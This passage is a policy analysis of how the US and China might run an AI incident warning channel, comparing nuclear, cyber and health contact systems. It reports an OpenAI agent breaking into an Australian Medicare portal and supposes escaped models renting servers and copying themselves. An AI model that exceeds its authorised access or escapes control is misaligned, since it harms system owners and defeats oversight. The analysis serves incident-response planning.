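The nuclear label could discourage China from agreeing to a link. In February 2026, China's disarmament ambassador repeated that the country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage, Liang reported. Beijing might see a link to a "nuclear" center as a first step toward them. This concern may have eased on November 19, when the leaders of the United States, Russia and China announced in Shenzhen that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But tying AI warnings to that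 dialogue would expose them to its disputes. The governments could instead sign a separate AI agreement and let Washington use the center's staff and equipment for its end of the line.

A bill before Congress would make this easier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8086* (2026), which two members introduced in March, would write the center into law and have it carry messages under confidence-building agreements as well as arms control treaties. An AI incident agreement would fit that description. The bill would also require at least one linguist on duty at all times who can translate both Mandarin and Russian and knows the technical side of arms control, but it does not require anyone on duty to know about AI.

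## Can cyber points of contact handle AI incidents?

Many cyber points of contact are technical specialists, unlike the officers behind the Defense Telephone Link or the watch officers at a nuclear risk reduction center. Someone who deals with computer break-ins every day would at least understand a warning that an AI agent was attacking hospital computers. States have also named many of these contacts, so a warning can reach countries with which the sender has no hotline.

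### How a request moves

The largest network is the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, which the UN opened in May 2024. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs maintains it as a password-protected website for governments. Officials can look up whom to contact, but the site does not store sensitive messages, so governments have to agree on their own channel for those.

Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, sets out the procedure that states agreed on for an inquiry:

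1. The official calls or emails the contact in the other country and gives a name and affiliation.
2. The official describes the incident in as much detail as possible.
3. The official asks for further information, leaves contact details and says how urgent the matter is.
4. The official proposes a channel for the rest of the conversation and names the agency that will handle this incident.

The recipient should answer immediately if possible. Otherwise, the recipient promises to look into the matter, estimates when a reply will come, and names an agency.

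The directory lists both diplomatic and technical contacts because they have different abilities. Suppose someone attacks German hospitals from servers in Thailand. The German technical contact can send the servers' addresses to a Thai counterpart, who can find the machines and try to get them disconnected. But neither specialist can say whether a government ordered the attack, or decide how to respond if one did. Diplomats can speak for their governments on these questions, though they would struggle to interpret the network records.

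The OSCE, a regional security organization, has an older network of cyber contacts. Its 57 members include the United States and Russia but not China. Under the eighth of the OSCE's 16 voluntary confidence-building measures on cybersecurity, each member names a contact, updates the details every year and reports any change within 30 days.

Most OSCE members can also send cyber notices over the OSCE Communications Network, a computer system that links their capitals. They have nine templates for these messages, including ones for reporting an incident, requesting information and expressing a concern. Extending even an existing link can take years when dozens of governments have to agree. The members agreed in 2013 to explore using the network for cyber matters but did not approve this until 2017.

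CERTs, where the technical contacts usually work, also contact each other directly. Many know each other through regional groups or FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. At the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* in July 2026, Tonga's delegate said that partners helped quickly when its health system was attacked in 2025 because Tonga had already built relationships with them. Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible.

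Direct contact of this kind is fast because it needs little approval, but it depends on people who already know each other. According to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), some states wanted the UN to adopt a separate measure on cooperation between CERTs, but it never did. The United States and Russia did make such contact official in their 2013 cyber arrangement.

### Do the contacts answer?

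The two networks have published different amounts of evidence about how well they work.

| | OSCE network | UN directory |
|---|---|---|
| Started | Agreed in 2013 | Opened in May 2024 |
| States with a contact | 56 of 57 | 92 at the opening, 125 by July 2026 |
| Tests | Twice a year | Twice a year |
| Response rate | "Good" overall, with no figure in Pleil's study | 60–70% in 2024 |
| Known uses | Kazakhstan, the Czech Republic and Germany have described theirs | Mostly known from complaints |

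The response rate among UN contacts is low for such an easy test. The Office for Disarmament Affairs emails every contact and asks only for confirmation that the message has arrived. Pleil writes that contacts have 48 hours to reply, while Dominioni reports a 24-hour limit for the first test. On either account, at least three in ten did not reply.

An average also gives little information about any particular country. In July 2026 Russia asked the UN to share the test results with states so that states could deal with "dead contacts", and the Dominican Republic wanted the response figures shared. The Dominican delegate added that a contact who exists on paper may not be able to respond around the clock, according to the United Nations transcript.

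The OSCE tests are more demanding. In the simplest test, contacts have 24 hours to confirm their details. In others, they have 48 hours to work through an incident affecting several countries, which requires them to consult other agencies and foreign counterparts. The OSCE Secretariat reports the results to members without naming countries. The UN held its first comparable exercise in March 2025, in which contacts practiced online with scenarios set in different time zones.

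The OSCE Secretariat does not track real use of its network, but Pleil found three states that had described theirs. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident. The Czech Republic warned other members about malicious activity against hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Since May 2022, Germany has used the network to share information about major incidents, including a 2023 attack on a company that runs computer systems for local governments. In these cases, no government reported harm that its own systems had caused abroad, but an AI incident channel would often require such reports.

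The OSCE still sees "significant untapped potential" in its network of contacts, according to *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, the page of a project that runs until the end of 2026. Many of the contacts have met in person, however. The OSCE says it brought together 86 of them, from 51 states, in Vienna in June 2024.

The best-known uses of the UN directory have ended in complaints. Russia says that some governments ignore its requests for political reasons, and that some states have listed people with no authority to help. Germany says that another state, which it did not name, kept sending it identical messages after the German cybersecurity agency had acknowledged the first ones and suggested involving a second authority. The directory connected the two governments, but they did not agree on what should happen next. An American inquiry about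 a Chinese AI model could go the same way if Beijing referred it to another office and Washington took this as a refusal.

The Dominican delegate also cited a ransomware attack on public services in Latin America a few years ago. The delegate said that trust from earlier confidence-building measures had made it easier to accept technical help, but that direct cooperation between specialists was what mattered during the emergency.

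### The directory since 2025

The UN working group that created the directory finished its work in July 2025. A permanent body, the Global Mechanism on ICT Security, has taken over the directory and must hold regular tests and exercises. The new body held its first full session in July 2026, and its expert groups are due to meet from December 7 to 11.

States have not agreed on a standard message. The UN Secretariat circulated an example in 2025, but the working group ran out of time to discuss it properly. Thailand wants to add fields for urgency and confidentiality. Russia thinks the example could work for diplomats but says technical contacts need more precise data. It has prepared its own drafts.

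Russia and the European Union also disagree about what the directory is for. Russia, which takes credit for proposing it, calls it the working group's main practical result and wants the new body to give it a separate agenda item. The EU sees it as a fallback. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, says in its *EU Statement* (2026) that the directory is useful when a government does not know whom to call and should not replace contacts that already work. On this view, the United States and China would need the directory for AI only until they had set up something better.

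The United States and China were among the states that at first hesitated over the points of contact directory. Governments raised concerns about its cost, effect on sovereignty and overlap with regional lists. Only governments can access the directory, so outsiders cannot see whom the two countries have listed.

### The US–China cybercrime hotline

The United States and China also have a cyber link. In September 2015, after years of American complaints about Chinese hackers stealing trade secrets, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime. Each government would respond to the other's requests for help with malicious activity coming from its territory. If problems arose with a request, officials could raise them over a hotline, which the two sides set up in 2016.

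The hotline belongs to law enforcement agencies, including the US Justice Department and China's Ministry of Public Security. In 2017, the first Trump administration replaced the dialogue with another, and the two sides said they would keep the hotline.

It is unclear what happened to the hotline afterwards. Freeman and McFarland include it in their history of US–Chinese crisis links but do not describe anyone using it. It may still have been used, since police forces rarely announce requests they make during an investigation. There is no good public evidence that the line still works, so the two governments would need to test it before relying on it for AI.

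If the line does work, it would be most suitable for the theft of model weights by criminals. American investigators could ask the Chinese police to find a server and preserve the evidence on it. The line would be less suitable for an accident, since a company whose AI agent escaped from a test may have committed no crime, and its government might not want to begin by calling the foreign police. Accusations of state hacking could also stop the two countries from cooperating, as they did when China left the joint cybersecurity working group in 2014.

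### Which AI incidents suit a cyber contact?

An AI agent that breaks into a network leaves much the same traces as a human intruder. The victim may find unfamiliar logins, stolen passwords and connections to outside servers. In either case, the CERT starts by isolating the affected computers, canceling the passwords and tracing the connections. It can ask a foreign CERT for help before anyone knows that AI was involved, which is an advantage over a separate AI channel. A foreign victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could use a cyber contact straight away.

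The main problem in such a case is time. An agent can move through several networks in the 24 or 48 hours that the tests give a contact to answer. Criminals can also automate their attacks, so faster answers would help with ordinary incidents too.

Loss of control is harder to handle if there is no break-in. An escaped model might rent servers with money it had earned online and run copies of itself there. The company that owned the servers would see a paying customer, and nobody would have a damaged network to report. A CERT that received a warning from abroad might have no legal power to close the account. It would then have to persuade the company or find another agency that could give an order.

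The theft of model weights starts as a cyber incident, because thieves normally have to get into a developer's computers to copy them. A CERT can help to trace the thieves, but finding the copies later is difficult. Specialists often recognize a malicious file by its signature, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the thieves train the model a little further or compress it, the signature changes. They may also keep the copy on their own computer, where no victim will notice it.

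Cyber points of contact are least suited to handling a misbehaving military drone, because a civilian CERT would first have to get the facts from the armed forces. The CERT might help afterwards if investigators suspected that someone had hacked the drone.

### What would a CERT need to know about a model?

A report on an ordinary intrusion lists the victim, the time, how the attacker got in, the network addresses involved and any malicious files. Analysts can take malware apart and warn other organizations what to look for. This works less well with an AI agent, which may try different steps against each target. The CERT would also need information about the model that runs the agent.

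| Question about the model | How the answer would help |
|---|---|
| Which model is it, and on whose computers is it running? | A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but not a copy elsewhere |
| What task did its operator set? | The task may indicate which target comes next |
| Which tools, accounts and passwords does it have? | The CERT can ask their owners to block them |
| How well did it find software flaws in tests? | A capable model may get past defenses that stop known attacks |
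| How much computing power does it need? | The answer limits the places where a copy could run |
| Is it working with other agents? | Stopping one may leave the others active |

The developer has most of these answers. In the United States, CAISI may also know how a model performed in tests. A foreign CERT is unlikely to have a contact at either, and the developer might be reluctant to discuss its model with a foreign government.

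The UN procedure already offers a way around this, because each side names the agency that will handle the particular incident. The American technical contact could take a call about a suspicious agent, confirm receipt and name CAISI to handle the rest. The foreign official would need to know only one number. But this would work only if the American contact and CAISI had agreed on it beforehand and someone at CAISI answered at night.

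The two sides would also need a way to say how serious an incident was. According to the Dominican delegate, countries in the Americas have a common scale for cyber incidents, which helps them decide which to deal with first. A scale based on damage so far could badly underrate an escaped model that had done no harm yet but was making copies of itself. A scale for AI incidents would have to account for what the model could do.

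Agreed definitions may matter less. OSCE members once planned to write a common glossary of cyber terms, and Serbia collected more than 2,000 terms from their official documents. The members no longer intend to agree on definitions because doing so proved too political, but they have kept their network running. Washington and Beijing, which cannot agree whether to call the technology "super intelligence" or AI, could likewise start exchanging messages without shared definitions by explaining their own terms to each other.

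### Adding AI to the directories

UN officials have begun to connect AI and cybersecurity. At the opening of the July session, disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu listed the effects of AI among the issues for the new body, according to the United Nations transcript. EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* reports that the EU wants practical work on what AI means for cybersecurity. The body's chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* says this brings the two fields under overlapping leadership for the first time.

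None of this is a proposal to add AI contacts or AI incidents to the directory, and no such proposal from 2025 or 2026 has become prominent. The UN's eight agreed confidence-building measures on cybersecurity do not mention AI. The EU's July statement on those measures discusses how to develop the directory but does not mention AI either.

A formal proposal would probably meet resistance. The new body decides everything by consensus, so a single state could block the proposal. Dominioni reports that in the working group's last year, several delegations argued against adding new measures before states had carried out the existing ones. Some had earlier objected to adding a platform for sharing information in real time, which an AI warning system might well need.

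Governments may not need a formal change to add AI expertise, because they choose their own contacts and some have already listed several. A state could add an AI specialist as another technical contact, or tell its existing contact whom to call about an AI model. The United States and China could do the same and give each other the names directly.

Using cyber points of contact for AI incidents would also be easier for small states than a separate AI list. Vanuatu's delegate complained in July that the UN directory, regional arrangements, direct links between CERTs and a separate cybercrime network often depend on the same few officials. Those officials would probably have to answer an AI line as well.

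## Which ministry should own the call?

A small state may have only a few officials who could take a call about AI. The United States and China each have a dozen offices that could take the call or pass it to another office, and by mid-November neither government had said which office would be responsible for the new channel.

### What ownership decides

Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, depending on the season, so a warning that a Chinese official sends in mid-afternoon arrives in Washington in the middle of the night. An office with a watch floor, where staff work in shifts, can handle this easily. An office that keeps business hours would have to hire night staff and keep them in practice through the many nights when nothing happens.

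Which ministry owns the line also affects how much the person who answers may say. Any duty officer can confirm that a message has arrived. But an official who tells a foreign government "we did not order this" speaks for the whole state, including its armed forces and intelligence services. A diplomat has the authority to say that, which a technical agency lacks, but would first have to ask the people who know whether it is true.

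Ministries tend to pass news to the people they deal with every day. A police ministry would tell its investigators, and a defense ministry would tell its commanders. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch went to Russia's foreign ministry but never reached the officers watching the radar. An AI warning could stall in the same way.

A ministry's other disputes can also disrupt the line it owns. China never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, as Elmgren and Koh point out, but it canceled so many of the military talks around the link that nobody could use the link. Tariff disputes could disrupt a line owned by trade officials, and indictments of hackers could disrupt one owned by the police.

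Each government will also draw conclusions from the other's choice of ministry. Asia Society expects the office each side puts in charge of the new AI dialogue to signal how that side thinks of the problem. Choosing an arms control bureau would suggest that a government sees AI as a kind of weapon, while choosing a trade office would suggest that it sees AI as mainly a commercial matter.

### The candidates

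Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who know how to test an advanced model often have little power to act on what they find, and those with power often cannot test one. Most of the entries below on knowledge and authority follow this account, while those on retaliation are inferences from past disputes.

| Body | Knowledge of AI models | Authority | Cover at night | Exposure to retaliation |
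|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Little, and a small staff | Leads the trade talks; close to the president | No known desk for foreign emergencies | High, through tariffs |
| US State Department | Little of its own | Speaks for the country abroad; cannot direct security agencies | Yes, including the nuclear risk reduction center (NRRC) | Medium |
| CAISI | The most experience of testing models | Advisory only | None announced | Medium, since it assesses Chinese models |
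| US Defense Department | Strong on its own systems and on cyber operations | Controls the armed forces under the president | Yes | High |
| White House | Has cyber and technology offices but few model testers | Can overrule every department | Yes | Medium, though any call is a political event |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Little; relies on outside experts | Speaks for the country abroad; cannot direct stronger ministries | Has a 24-hour consular line but no known AI desk | Medium |
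| CAC | Strong on civilian models | Regulates AI services; close to the leadership | Possible through the national CERT | Medium |
| Chinese defense ministry | Can ask military specialists | Little room to decide alone | Has the DTL, but may not answer | High |
| Chinese public security ministry | Strong on networks and cybercrime | Police powers | Yes | High, after hacking charges |
| Vice Premier He Lifeng | Not his field | Politburo rank; leads the trade talks | None known | High, through tariffs and chip controls |

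CAISI has the technical knowledge, but its position is insecure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder how long their contact there would stay in the job. They may also distrust an agency whose assessments of Chinese models are, according to Asia Society, sometimes politicized.

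The State Department can speak to Beijing and has staff on duty all night, but it would have to ask someone else what a message about an AI model meant. Elmgren and Koh expect its new Bureau of Emerging Threats to deal with dangers from models with advanced cyber capabilities, but that role would not necessarily give the bureau the power to demand information from a company or another department. Asia Society sees the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability as the natural home for questions of escalation. The State Department would therefore first have to decide which of its bureaus should own the call.

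The White House can end a dispute between departments, but several of its offices are competing over AI. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy, tried to take the lead on frontier models and played a major part in drafting a June 2026 executive order. The order sets up classified tests of new models' cyber capabilities, which are voluntary for developers. The White House science office, under Michael Kratsios, has focused on promoting AI.

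White House staff also tend to leave with the president. The National Security Council and a State Department envoy led the American side at the first US–Chinese government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That channel did not survive the change of administration. Asia Society blames this mainly on both sides sending generalists, who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. Brookings also says the Geneva meeting stalled, and recommends delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts.

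The Defense Department is the obvious source of facts about a stray drone, and it includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which knows a great deal about AI and cyberattacks. But a Chinese official would be unlikely to trust a warning from the NSA because it is an intelligence agency, and Asia Society does not consider it a logical participant in the early talks. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting since April 2024. It is not a serious candidate to own a line to Beijing, but whoever does own the line should be able to call the department for advice.

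In Beijing, the foreign ministry would be the visible owner but probably a weak one. Asia Society finds that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the CAC, the police or the armed forces. The public security ministry regulates the security of companies' networks and investigates cybercrime, so it could act against a server faster than a diplomat could. But if it owned the line, every accident would start to look like a criminal case. The armed forces follow commercial AI through their own scouting groups and report to their own leaders, so the defense ministry might hear of a problem without the civilian regulators knowing.

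The CAC learns about large language models through the security assessments it requires from their developers, and it has access to senior leaders through the Communist Party commission that oversees it. Cai Qi, effectively President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on that commission, and Asia Society expects the CAC's assessments of AI threats to reach the top leadership quickly. That speed would be useful in an emergency, but it could also turn a routine technical message into a political matter within hours. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which could make American officials reluctant to send the CAC anything embarrassing.

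China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan treats AI security incidents as a national emergency, which gives all these bodies a reason to prepare. Xi has also repeatedly called for risk warning and emergency response systems, and recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. But recognizing AI emergencies does not settle who should take a foreign government's call about one. Asia Society concludes that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks.

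### A diplomat with a technical deputy

Elmgren and Koh suggest getting around the gap by giving the channel two hosts on each side. The State Department would lead in Washington, with support from CAISI, and the foreign ministry would work with the CAC in Beijing. The diplomats would serve as recognized contacts, and the technical agencies would explain the incident. They present this as one option among several, since the best hosts depend on the form the wider dialogue takes.

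Their main reason for preferring civilian agencies is still that military links are easier to disrupt, but they also have practical reasons for choosing the State Department and CAISI. The State Department already runs the NRRC, and CAISI would extend its work with developers. The administration's AI Action Plan also instructs CAISI to establish standards for responding to AI incidents.

The proposed "AI Risk Reduction Center" would borrow its leadership arrangement from the NRRC, which has a diplomat as director and a military deputy. The new center's director would come from the State Department and its deputy from CAISI.

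The comparison makes CAISI look somewhat better suited to the role than it is. An Air Force deputy at the NRRC belongs to the service that operates America's land-based nuclear missiles. That service has the facts about a launch and is under orders to share them. A deputy from CAISI would know whom to call at Anthropic or OpenAI, which would help a lot in an emergency at night, but could not order anyone there to answer. The deputy would not know whom to call about a military accident, so the center would probably need a military officer as well.

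Rank is an issue on the Chinese side. If the foreign ministry led, it would depend on a partner that has better access to the leadership and doesn't have to follow the ministry's instructions. Elmgren and Koh therefore suggest the CAC as an alternative lead, which would connect the channel directly to technical experts. They add that the CAC should take part as a state body. It is also a Party organ under another name, and foreign governments normally deal with the state.

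Sun Xiaobo already combines some of these roles in China. He heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, is its coordinator for AI affairs, and co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. His natural counterpart would be an American arms control official. Asia Society warns that an arms control framework may not work for rules on testing and releasing models, because so much commercial interest is at stake. That objection is weaker for an incident line, since a warning about an escaped model does not restrict what companies may sell.

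### The Treasury's claim

So far, trade negotiators have handled most of the AI talks between China and the United States. On September 24, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI at the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry said China would stay in close touch about follow-up work under the same mechanism. It made this statement before the two governments announced the incident channel, so the statement does not settle who will run the channel.

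The main attraction of this track is its access to the two presidents. President Donald Trump authorized Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the trade talks. His Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, sits on the Politburo, which ranks just below the Party's top body, the Politburo Standing Committee. If the facts were clear and a decision were needed, these two officials could probably get one faster than duty officers at the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry.

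The trade track has also continued during disputes. In July, He complained to Bessent on a video call about recent American trade restrictions, Global Times reported, and two months later he traveled to New York for more talks. Each government needs these talks to get what it wants from the other.

That mutual need also makes it risky to put trade officials in charge of the line. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that on the weekend Bessent proposed the AI alerts, the same negotiators agreed to start operating a new "Board of Trade" and discussed which goods might qualify for lower tariffs. Stanciuc noted that the tariff truce and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths, metals that many high-tech products require, were both due to expire on November 10. A negotiator who wanted a concession on rare earths could postpone a test of the AI line or a meeting of experts until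 the other side gave way, without cutting the line itself.

Bessent's other duties make him an awkward person to confide in, because Chinese officials who had to admit that one of their models had escaped would be telling someone they would soon face in tariff talks. In June he described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI and threatened retaliation against anyone who tried to "weaponise supply chains" (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In November he discussed trade ties and the alert channel in the same speech (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

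There is no public evidence that either side has yet traded the channel for anything. But a channel that exists only on paper has little bargaining value, and the temptation to use it as leverage may grow once both governments rely on it. Brookings recommends keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the AI talks. That would be harder if the same small team handled everything.

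The Treasury is also poorly equipped for the daily work. Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle just to coordinate the other agencies that want to join the dialogue. In Beijing, He Lifeng oversees finance and commerce, but another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology, and the CAC reports through the Party's cyberspace system. A warning sent to He Lifeng's office would therefore have to pass into areas overseen by other senior leaders before a specialist saw it.

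Bessent and He would be more useful negotiating the channel than operating it. They could agree on the rules, get the presidents to approve them, and step in later if the two offices disagreed about a message. A duty officer could then send the first warning without involving anyone who was bargaining over tariffs that week.

### What health and nuclear contacts show

Two older international systems require each country to name a contact and keep it available at all hours. Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on warning the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks, that contact is a "National Focal Point". National officials assess whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, the country must notify the WHO within 24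 hours of the assessment. The focal point must also gather information from other ministries and pass the WHO's messages on to them.

Packer and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points Experiences in Carrying Out Their Functions*, asked the contacts how this worked. They invited all 196 member countries in late 2019, and 121 representatives replied. Most knew how to notify the WHO and thought they had the expertise for the job. The main problems they reported included limited access to important ministries or a lack of cooperation from them, and a lack of authority to report a possible emergency.

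These are the contacts' own opinions, and the weakest offices may have been the least likely to reply, so the survey could understate the problem. Weeks after it closed, on January 1, 2020, the WHO asked Chinese authorities about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, according to its timeline of the COVID-19 pandemic. It repeated the request the next day and received information on January 3, although the rules call for at least an initial reply within 24 hours. A designated contact and a written deadline were not enough to produce a prompt answer, though the timeline does not show where the delay arose.

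CAISI could easily end up like these focal points, and so could China's foreign ministry. Each would know how to send a warning but would need other bodies to supply the facts and perhaps permission. In 2021 a WHO review committee recommended that countries legislate to give their focal points authority and enough seniority to deal with every relevant sector. In 2024 WHO members amended the regulations to add a "National IHR Authority" in each country, which coordinates the work across government. Both steps were meant to strengthen authority and coordination, which suggests that the focal points' main problem was not a lack of expertise.

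The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation before Moscow announced the accident. Under the convention, a country that has an accident must promptly notify any state that could be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States and China are both parties. The duty covers accidents at private companies' facilities as well as government ones, and Washington would likewise be dealing with a private company's accident if a commercial AI model escaped.

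The nuclear system separates answering the phone from deciding what to say. Each country names a warning point, which must be reachable at all times, and a competent authority, which verifies the facts and approves what the country sends. Staff at the warning point do not need to understand reactors as long as they know whom to call. The IAEA regularly tests whether the contacts respond.

Serious nuclear accidents are rare, so the convention has rarely been tested in practice. Nuclear regulators can also generally require plant operators to report accidents, an advantage an AI channel would lack because CAISI's arrangements with AI developers are voluntary. Still, the division of labor would suit AI well, since no single candidate in either capital combines the night staff, the knowledge and the authority.

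In Washington, the State Department's watch floor could be the warning point, with a CAISI specialist on call. The competent authority could be a senior State Department official whom the president has authorized in advance to speak for the government on AI incidents. A presidential order could require the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Treasury to answer that official's questions within an hour. Without that order, the State Department would have the same trouble with other departments that health focal points reported.

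In Beijing, either the foreign ministry or the Cyberspace Administration of China could answer the phone, but neither can order the armed forces to hand over information. Only the Party leadership could arrange that. American officials could not check directly whether it had, but they could test the line late at night Beijing time by sending a harmless question that only another ministry could answer. If a reply arrived before morning, the Chinese office probably had the authority it needed.

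## What happens when one incident falls under several channels?

Even when a government has chosen one office to take calls about AI, a warning can go to a different one. In September 2026, OpenAI told an Australian agency that an OpenAI agent had broken into a health data portal. Nine days passed before the news reached the officials who coordinate the country's response to cyber emergencies.

### A warning in a public inbox

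The portal publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies under Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, received OpenAI's warning. On November 23 the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, released in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Most of the timeline below comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on those documents. Dates and times are Australian.

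| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
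| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff see the email during a daily check | 84 |
| September 14 | Specialists begin checking whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| September 15 | They confirm it, and Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber defense agency | 88 |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have all heard | 92 |
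| September 22 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |

The date for the Signals Directorate comes from the Guardian, cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The date of the briefing comes from Gallagher, quoted by the Associated Press in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

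OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. The company found the breach while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company then waited to tell the government because it wanted to give a full account. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and later admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

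The other nine days passed inside the Australian government. The email went unread for almost 36 hours because staff checked that inbox once a day. Work then stopped for the weekend. On Monday, specialists returned to the matter and set out to confirm the flaw before raising the alarm, as security teams normally do with a tip from a stranger.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later reviewed the government's handling of the case. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the existing procedures work well for malicious cyberattacks but were not designed to recognize a novel incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the event was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. The choice of inbox probably made this worse. The message went to staff who handle reports of software flaws, and they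 treated it as a flaw report. It did report a flaw, but it also described the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to Australian government systems.

Services Australia was also slow to reply. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not contact the company for details until September 22, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny. Gallagher said that until the briefing that day, the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing.

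OpenAI also warned the affected bodies separately. By its own account, summarized in Bot Mutiny, it told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on September 10, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on September 18, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24. The institute heard last, even though the agent had tried it just before turning to the Medicare portal. OpenAI had decided that the activity at the institute fell below its disclosure threshold, because the data the agents obtained seemed to be public and their attempts to get around access controls had failed. An office that received all four warnings could have seen the connection much sooner.

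The case is an imperfect guide to a US–Chinese emergency. A company sent the warning, so the case doesn't show how long the American government would take to approve one. Australia is an American ally, and its officials had no reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the intrusion. The harm was also small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The agent had finished its work in June, so a few more days in September did little damage.

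But these differences make the nine days more worrying. The sender wrote in English, admitted fault, described the flaw and offered help, which made the message easier to handle than most warnings between rivals would be.

### How overlap goes wrong

When several offices could place a call, each may leave it to another. A developer might tell CAISI about an escaped agent, and CAISI might assume the State Department was already talking to Beijing. The State Department might hear that a military network was involved and leave the matter to the Pentagon. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny. Altman may not have known about it, or may have thought the security team was dealing with it.

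Two offices may both send a message and contradict each other. Even a single sender can contradict itself over time. In an email on September 10, OpenAI reported no evidence that its model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. By the end of the month, its public account listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Investigators often learn more as they go, and there is no sign that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. But if a Chinese official received one of those statements from each of two American departments on the same night, the official might well conclude that one department was lying.

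Conflicting accounts also let the receiver choose which one to use. The Medicare breach, for example, was described in several ways. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found that the portal's own code sent requests to a service that needed no login, so the agent may partly have done what the site allowed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was unclear whether the event counted as a hack. The Australian government called it a breach and looked into criminal charges. If Washington sent Beijing two differing accounts of an incident, Chinese officials could quote the more alarming one to justify suspending talks or the milder one to protect them.

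The choice of line also affects how people interpret a message. A military line can make a technical fault look like a threat. The opposite happened with the Medicare email, where an inbox for routine tips made an unusual event look routine. If an AI incident started in civilian computers and spread to military ones, the people who received the first warning might underrate it, and those who received the next might overrate it.

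### Sixteen pairs or one

Suppose four agencies on each side could reasonably take part: the State Department, the Pentagon, CAISI and the Justice Department in Washington, and the foreign ministry, the defense ministry, the CAC and the public security ministry in Beijing. If any American agency may contact any Chinese one, there are 16 possible pairs. Most would never be used, but in an emergency nobody could be sure which ones were in use.

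If each government instead chooses one of its four agencies as an entry point, only one pair of agencies has to communicate across the border. Each entry point then needs internal handoffs to its government's three other agencies, which makes 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 connections in all. The reduction grows with the number of agencies. Six on each side would make 36 possible pairs, but only 11 connections through entry points.

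However, a single entry point lengthens the path. A warning from the Pentagon to China's defense ministry would go to the American entry point, then to the Chinese entry point, and then to the ministry, taking three steps instead of one. If each step had a 90 percent chance of working promptly (an invented figure), a direct message would get through promptly 90 percent of the time and a three-step message about 73 percent of the time.

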